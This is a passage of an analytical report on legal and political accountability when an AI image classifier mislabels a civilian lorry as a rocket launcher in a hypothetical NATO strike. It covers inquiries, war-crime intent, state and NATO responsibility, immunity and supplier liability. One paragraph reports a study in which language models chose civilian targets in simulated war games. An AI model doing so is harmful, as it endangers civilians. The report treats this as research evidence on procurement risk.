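| Joint | NATO's board on Kunduz, 2009 | Experts from several countries, and quick | The commander appoints it, and the report may stay secret |
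| Independent | Hawija, 2020 to 2025 | Can criticise the minister and the system | Slow, and allies need not cooperate |

The Mosul committee was far from ideal because it consisted of ministry staff, including communications staff to advise on publicity. Yet it contradicted the Americans and found that the Dutch air force had bombed civilians, so an internal inquiry can be honest. The independent commission on Hawija, whose report the ministry has received (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Netherlands Ministry of Defence receives Sorgdrager Committee report*, 2025), went further into the government's own failures.

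In the lorry case, only a joint team could collect all four parties' records quickly. It should secure them within days, include someone who can test the classifier, and exclude everyone who approved the strike or the software. An independent inquiry in D could then use the team's findings and publish what it can. Without the joint team, D would have to ask its allies for documents and might get no more than the public has seen of the Pentagon's Minab inquiry.

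### What parliaments can obtain

Since 2020 the Dutch defence ministry has told parliament within a week when it opens an investigation into civilian deaths. MPs received the Mosul report with operational details and names blacked out, and the Tweede Kamer's *Afronding intern onderzoek geweldsaanwending Mosul, Irak, 22 maart 2016* (2026) lists a technical briefing on 21 May. The ministry has also released the coordinates of almost 2,200 weapon deployments against Islamic State, to within 100 metres, according to Airwars. The coordinates help outsiders match a reported death with a Dutch bomb. Such outside checks are a useful supplement to official ones, since Airwars says its referrals prompted more than 70% of the coalition's own investigations.

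The German parliament obtained more by setting up a commission of inquiry into Kunduz. The commission questioned Colonel K. and, according to Hanan, the American pilots, the interpreter and the surviving tanker driver. It concluded that Colonel K. had partly violated NATO's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, though it found his decision understandable. The prosecutor had treated a breach of those rules as irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. A parliament can also ask whether a decision was wise, a question that a criminal investigation does not have to answer.

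Neither parliament could compel an ally. *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking documenten over de wapeninzet in Hawija* (Open Nieuwsbank, 2020) records that the Dutch minister sent MPs American papers on Hawija in 2020, after their release under the US freedom of information law. D's parliament can question D's minister but cannot summon A's analyst or an engineer from B's company. It has the most influence before it approves a deployment, when it can insist on seeing a written agreement that gives investigators access to all four parts of the log.

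## Who is legally responsible for a wrong classification

An investigation can establish how a farm lorry was labelled a "rocket launcher", but not who is legally responsible for it. Four kinds of legal responsibility may apply to the strike, and each has its own test.

| Who may be responsible | Test | Effect of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| An individual, for a war crime | The person meant to attack civilians or civilian objects | Usually a defence, because the person believed the label |
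| A commander, for subordinates' crimes | The commander controlled them, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to act | Usually leaves no crime for the commander to answer for |
| A state | The act counts as the state's own and breaks one of its obligations | No excuse if the state skipped feasible checks |
| NATO | The same two conditions, applied to an organisation | Much the same, but immunity keeps most claims out of court |

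A strike can violate the law of armed conflict without leading to criminal charges. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The US military found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, and it disciplined 16 of them. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

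### Why an honest mistake is rarely a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to "intentionally" direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent. The statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so an officer who approves a strike because they believe an AI system's wrong label lacks that intent, even if a more careful officer would have opened the image. The officer's own country may still punish the carelessness under its military law.

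Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and courts disagree about whether it is enough to convict. ICC judges have required near certainty that the crime would result. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that a reckless attack on civilians counts as a wilful one under Additional Protocol I, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. The UN mission's finding that the United States knew of the risk in Minab fits the tribunal's standard better than the ICC's.

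At the loose setting, only 15% of the "launcher" flags from B's classifier are right. An officer who knows that rate and orders an attack on one flagged vehicle without checking it will probably hit something else, but that outcome is not nearly certain. If the officer instead orders attacks on every flagged vehicle, they are practically certain to hit civilians and can hardly claim an honest mistake.

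Prosecutors have an even weaker case when the wrong information comes from somebody else. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also advised against blaming senior leaders, because another agency had misinformed them. D's crew and the commander in C could both rely on that reasoning if the label came from A.

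### Which allies are outside the ICC

All of NATO's 32 members except the United States and Türkiye belong to the ICC. Viktor Orbán's government gave notice of Hungary's withdrawal in 2025. His successor, Péter Magyar, reversed the decision shortly before it would have taken effect on 2 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*.

The International Criminal Court can try nationals of its members, and anyone who commits a crime on a member's territory. In principle, this covers an American pilot who attacks civilians in Poland. The United States rejects this jurisdiction and has imposed sanctions on the court. Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026) reports that Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands objected to the sanctions in October.

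The ICC is unlikely to take the lorry case in any event, because it acts only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so, and it concentrates on grave cases. D's own prosecutors will almost certainly decide whether anyone faces trial.

### Whether an error rate puts a commander on notice

A commander can also be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecution must prove that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or "should have known" about the crime, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or report it. Additional Protocol I is a little more lenient towards commanders who did not know of the crime, since they must have had information that should have alerted them to it. The Rome Statute may also require commanders to seek out such information.

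Suppose the commander in C has a test report showing that 85% of the flags are wrong. The commander has to be on notice of a crime, and the report gives notice only of likely mistakes. If the officers who acted on the label honestly believed it, they committed no crime, so the commander has none to answer for. The classifier does not count as a subordinate, because it cannot form an intent.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper mainly about cyber operations, argues that command responsibility makes this problem worse. It adds that a commander who authorised a system months earlier can deny knowing what it would do on a particular day.

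An error rate can help to convict a commander if there is also evidence of what people knew and did. Staff who know that most flags are wrong and keep passing them on for attack unchecked may be committing a crime, at least where recklessness is enough for guilt. A commander who has read the report of the error rate and watched them do this has a weak defence. A commander who personally orders such attacks is responsible for the order, whatever the subordinates believed.

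Control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, which is harder to prove in an alliance. The commander in C can cancel the strike but can't court-martial D's pilot. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on a commander whose troops were in another country. A NATO commander could make a similar argument, but would still have to report suspected crimes to D.

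### When the strike is a state's act

States are easier to hold responsible than people because state responsibility generally doesn't require a guilty mind. Intent matters only if the rule in question requires it, as Just Security explains in an article on stray drones in the Baltic.

The two remaining conditions are that the act counts as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and that it breaks an obligation. Attribution is simple for D because its air force is an organ of the state. Whatever the air force does in its official capacity is D's act, even if a pilot exceeds orders. Using software makes no difference. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes this point about military cyber commands, where attribution does not depend on "who or what executed the action".

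The second condition is harder. D breaks its duty to verify targets if it skips a feasible check. Lawyers disagree about whether D broke any rule if it did everything feasible and still hit a lorry. Governments avoid the question by paying without admitting liability. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people, and in 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. It also paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured over the embassy in Belgrade, and $28 million for the building.

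D might argue that it had lent its pilot to another state. Article 6 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility allows for this, but the International Law Commission reads it narrowly. The borrowing state must have exclusive direction and control of the borrowed person, who must be exercising that state's governmental authority. In one old case, a British consul in Persia lost some papers while temporarily running the French consulate. The arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for his negligence because he had been acting for France.

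Unlike the consul, D's pilot is not under another country's exclusive control, because D keeps full command and its red card holder can refuse the strike. An analyst from D who works in A's intelligence service and takes orders only from A is much closer to the consul's position.

### Several states responsible for one lorry

Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may pursue any of them but cannot recover more in total than it lost. A state that pays may have a claim against the others.

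Nauru used this approach against Australia, which had administered the island on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. Australia objected that Nauru could not sue it alone. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in 1992 but did not decide whether Australia would owe the whole sum or only a share. Australia then settled for the full amount of the claim, and Britain and New Zealand later agreed to contribute.

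In the lorry case, A and D have more likely committed separate wrongs that caused the same damage. The Commission's example is the Corfu Channel case, in which British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines. The court held Albania responsible because it knew or should have known about them and failed to warn the ships, and nobody suggested that Yugoslavia's part reduced Albania's responsibility. By the same logic, if A had a duty to warn and kept quiet, and D failed to check the target, neither failure excuses the other.

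How a coalition organises itself can change who is legally responsible for a wrong classification. If the four countries set up a joint targeting cell as a common organ, outside any international organisation, the cell's acts may count as the acts of all four.

### NATO and the test of effective control

NATO is a legal person and can itself break international law. The Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) follow the same pattern as the rules for states. A target proposal by an officer fully seconded to the headquarters in C counts as NATO's act.

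Article 7 covers forces that a country lends to an organisation but still partly controls, such as D's aircraft. Their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". The test is who actually controlled this strike, whatever the organisation chart shows. The commentary on the 2011 articles gives the example of the UN force in Somalia in the 1990s, whose commander lacked effective control of several contingents because they kept consulting their capitals before obeying him. A red card holder who telephones D's defence ministry is doing much the same. According to the commentary, one act can also be attributed to both a state and an organisation, although this is likely to be uncommon.

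In the best-known judgment on the subject, however, the European Court of Human Rights rejected two complaints about KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo (*Behrami and Saramati*, 2007). The first arose in March 2000, when children in Mitrovica, where French KFOR troops were in charge, found unexploded bomblets from NATO's air campaign. One went off, killing a boy, Gadaf Behrami, and badly injuring his brother. In the second, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that KFOR had detained him without a proper trial. The Court reasoned that the UN Security Council had authorised KFOR and kept "ultimate authority and control", so KFOR's acts were in principle the UN's. The Court could not hear the complaints because the UN has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

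The Commission objects in its commentary that ultimate control "hardly implies a role in the act in question", and cites more than a dozen critical articles, including "As Bad as It Gets" by Marko Milanovic and Tatjana Papić. The UN Secretary-General also distanced himself from the ruling in 2008, writing that the UN's responsibility extended only as far as its effective operational control.

The critics have the better argument. The Security Council had nothing to do with clearing bomblets in Mitrovica, just as the North Atlantic Council has nothing to do with the lorry by the barn. If a court applied the *Behrami* reasoning to a purely NATO operation, it would attribute D's strike to the North Atlantic Council, and the family would face NATO, which, like the UN, has not joined the Convention.

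Later courts have not agreed on a test. In 2011 the Strasbourg court held Britain responsible for detaining a man in Iraq, because the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. A Dutch appeal court applied the effective control test to the Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica and held the Netherlands responsible. But British courts followed *Behrami* in two more recent cases, according to *What's Wrong with Behrami and Saramati*. A country in D's position should expect its judges to treat the strike as its own act, but an opposing lawyer could cite the British cases.

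Even if a strike is legally a state's act, the European Convention on Human Rights protects the victim only if he was within that state's jurisdiction. *Attribution*, a chapter published by Leiden University, quotes two judges of the European Court of Human Rights who warned against confusing attribution with jurisdiction. Their case concerned an Iraqi whom troops shot at a Dutch-run checkpoint in a British-led sector. The Netherlands lost because it had kept full command of its soldiers and had investigated the death badly.

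### NATO's immunity and the route through national courts

Immunity stops a court from hearing a claim but does not remove legal responsibility. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction for the UN in 1999, and it also applies to NATO.

A 1951 treaty protects NATO's civilian bodies from every form of legal process unless NATO waives the protection. The position of the military headquarters is less clear, because their 1952 protocol allows a supreme headquarters to be a defendant. But in 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that SHAPE was immune in a dispute over fuel bills from Afghanistan. The driver's family is unlikely to get a hearing if a fuel company with a written contract could not.

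The family cannot go to the International Court of Justice, because only states can bring cases there. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members in 1999 over their bombing of the country, the court dismissed all ten cases for lack of jurisdiction. The family also cannot sue D in A's courts, because states are generally immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in a war.

Each country's own courts are the most practical remaining route for claims, though often a poor one. American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat. German courts rejected Abdul Hanan's claim over the 2009 strike near Kunduz, but Dutch courts are more open to such claims, as the Chora case showed.

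The nearest precedent for a claim against A comes from the Serbian town of Varvarin, where NATO aircraft killed ten people on a bridge in May 1999. The families sued Germany, whose aircraft had not dropped the bombs. They argued that Germany had supported the attack and could have vetoed the target, but they lost at every level. German judges held in 2006 that even if German officers had agreed to put the bridge on the target list, they could assume that the allies who attacked it would obey the law. A could likewise argue that it was entitled to assume D would obey the law.

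If the barn is on an ally's territory, NATO's 1951 agreement on the status of forces provides a simpler scheme. The host country pays people whom a visiting force has harmed, and normally recovers 75% from the country responsible. If nobody can tell which force did the damage, the countries share the cost. The agreement suspends this scheme for war damage, but it would otherwise suit the lorry case well.

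### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that the trouble goes deeper than courts and immunities. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Once a machine learns, its maker and operator can in principle no longer predict its behaviour.
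3. They are therefore not responsible for that behaviour, and neither is anyone else.

Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, which leaves society with the responsibility gap. Sparrow (2007) goes further in *Killer robots*, arguing that using autonomous weapons is unethical because someone must be answerable for each death in a just war, out of respect for the people killed. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and argues that nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have disclosed that it could attack the wrong target, and in any case they built it to make its own choices. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine is pointless unless it can suffer.

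He concedes that requiring a person to approve each attack avoids the problem for a while. But he thinks a version of it returns when people rely heavily on a machine's judgment. His example is a pilot whose screen shows icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe, which is close to what an officer in C sees.

The second premise is the weak point. A can measure how often B's classifier misidentifies lorries, even though nobody can predict which ones, and a person can be responsible for accepting a known risk. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues similarly that the commander had a choice about switching the system on and could foresee that it might err. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for shells that land off target. He rejects it only for machines that really choose their own ends. An image classifier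 has no ends, so on his own terms the reasoning for artillery also applies to it.

Others reply that responsibility lies within the organisation. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places it in the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people who each control part of an operation. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high rank could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque. This would tell the family who is responsible, though it seems unfair to punish a general for an error no general could have prevented. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", under which the state would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have at least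 affirmed the principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

None of these replies closes the gap in criminal law. If everyone made an honest mistake, nobody is guilty, and paying compensation does not change that. This was already true of the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve machine learning.

### Too many responsible parties

*Uncovering the gap*, a recent philosophy paper, argues that many supposed responsibility gaps are the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to identify who is responsible. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people.

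Kiener distinguishes being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. People are answerable if they helped to cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He starts with a driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should punish the driver, but it would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and walk away without giving the parents an explanation. Kiener thinks every engineer, tester and user who contributed to an AI accident, however slightly, also owes an explanation. Each person's duty to answer doesn't shrink when more people are involved, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

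In the four-country example, A's release officer, the company's engineers, the duty officer in C and D's red card holder all helped to cause the driver's death, and all had some duty to prevent it. Responsibility is therefore better described as shared among many parties than as missing. In practice, though, it can feel missing to the driver's family, which has to approach four governments, a company and an alliance. The law could deal with this by letting victims claim full compensation from one party, but the Commission found no general rule of that kind between states.

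### What the supplier owes

Because B's company is private, its acts would count as B's only if B's law had given it governmental powers, or if it had acted on B's instructions or under B's control. The Commission gives private prison guards as one example of people who exercise such powers, but selling a classifier is ordinary business.

A's claim against the company depends on their contract. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at a multiple of the price and promise no particular accuracy. A supplier would also try to divide the blame, as Palantir did after Minab when it said it was not responsible for the underlying data. A can ask for better terms before it signs, such as a maximum error rate for each label and a duty to disclose known faults. Without a maximum error rate in the contract, it is hard to prove that a wrong label breached it.

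A buyer can be careless in choosing a supplier. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three language models through 90 simulated crises and counted how often they chose civilian targets. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 chose them 3.47 times per simulation on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 chose them 0.90 times. These are old, general-purpose models playing a war game, so the figures are only weak evidence about a current image classifier. Choosing a model still means choosing a level of legal risk, and a buyer who never compared the candidates would struggle to defend the choice.

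The driver's family has no contract with the company and would have to sue for negligence or a defective product. Such suits are hard to win under American law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter, the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from liability if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company that sells a standard product and hides a known fault would fail at least one of these conditions. But American courts have also blocked claims that arise from combat. In 1992, a federal appeals court dismissed a case that families of the airliner's passengers had brought against the government and the makers of the *Vincennes*'s air-defence system.

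The EU's new product liability directive makes European law more promising for claimants. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require the victim to prove fault. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control, even if the product was sound when sold. Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no general exemption for military products. It may still not help the family of someone killed in a war outside the EU. The family would first have to show that European law applies, and the company would argue that officers in C and D made the decisions that caused the death. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

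### The lorry under three causes

Suppose first that A's data was old. A launcher stood by the barn three weeks ago, and the classifier labelled it correctly, but A's software stamped the label with the time of sending instead of the time of the image. D's officer asked how old the image was and was told "four minutes". D has probably broken no rule, because it made a feasible check and received a false answer.

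A is the obvious party to blame, but its legal duty is uncertain. Article 16 doesn't make A responsible, since A knew of no unlawful strike. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and this duty arguably covers a country that supplies targets. The Corfu Channel case gives that argument some support, though it concerned a danger in Albania's own waters. The family could therefore have no claim that is sure to succeed, even though A's mistake killed the driver.

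Suppose the company sent a faulty update. The new version mistakes bundles of pipes for launch tubes, and A installed it overnight without running its own test images. A has a good claim against the company if the contract set an error rate, but the company will point out that A skipped the test. Skipping it also strengthens the argument that A failed to take constant care. The family's best hope is a product liability claim in Europe. B bears no state responsibility unless it knew of the fault and helped anyway.

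In the third version, A's data was up to date, but the classifier made one of its usual mistakes. A attached a warning that nobody had looked at the image. D's officer had an hour and could have asked for the image, but did not. D has broken its duty to verify the target, and A's mistake does not reduce D's responsibility.

The table shows how the claims would probably turn out. It covers only responsibility, so a claim that "succeeds" may still face one of the obstacles in national courts.

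| Claim | Old data from A | Faulty update from B's company | Skipped check by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime by D's officer | Fails | Fails | Fails if the officer believed the label; unsettled if the officer thought it was probably wrong |
| Command responsibility | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless subordinates committed crimes that the commander ignored |
| Against D | Probably fails | Probably fails if D made every feasible check | Succeeds |
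| Against A | Unsettled | Unsettled, but stronger because A skipped its test | Fails, unless A knew that D habitually skipped checks |
| Against B as a state | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Against NATO | Unsettled, and immunity blocks it | Unsettled, and immunity blocks it | Stronger if C also skipped the check, but immunity blocks it |
| Family against B's company | Fails | Unsettled in Europe, probably fails in the United States | Probably fails |
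| A against B's company | Fails | Depends on the contract | Fails, unless the error rate exceeded the contract's limit |

Real cases will often combine these causes, or the log will be too poor to separate them. The four countries can prepare for that by agreeing in advance how to divide whatever D pays the family. They could use the formula in the 1972 convention on damage by space objects. When two states' satellites collide and harm a third state, the third state may claim full compensation from either. The two then divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

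Such an agreement binds only the countries that sign it. Likewise, according to the commentary on the 2011 articles, the UN's contracts with countries that send peacekeepers can settle who pays in the end but cannot take away a victim's claim. The family could still sue whichever country has courts that would hear their case.
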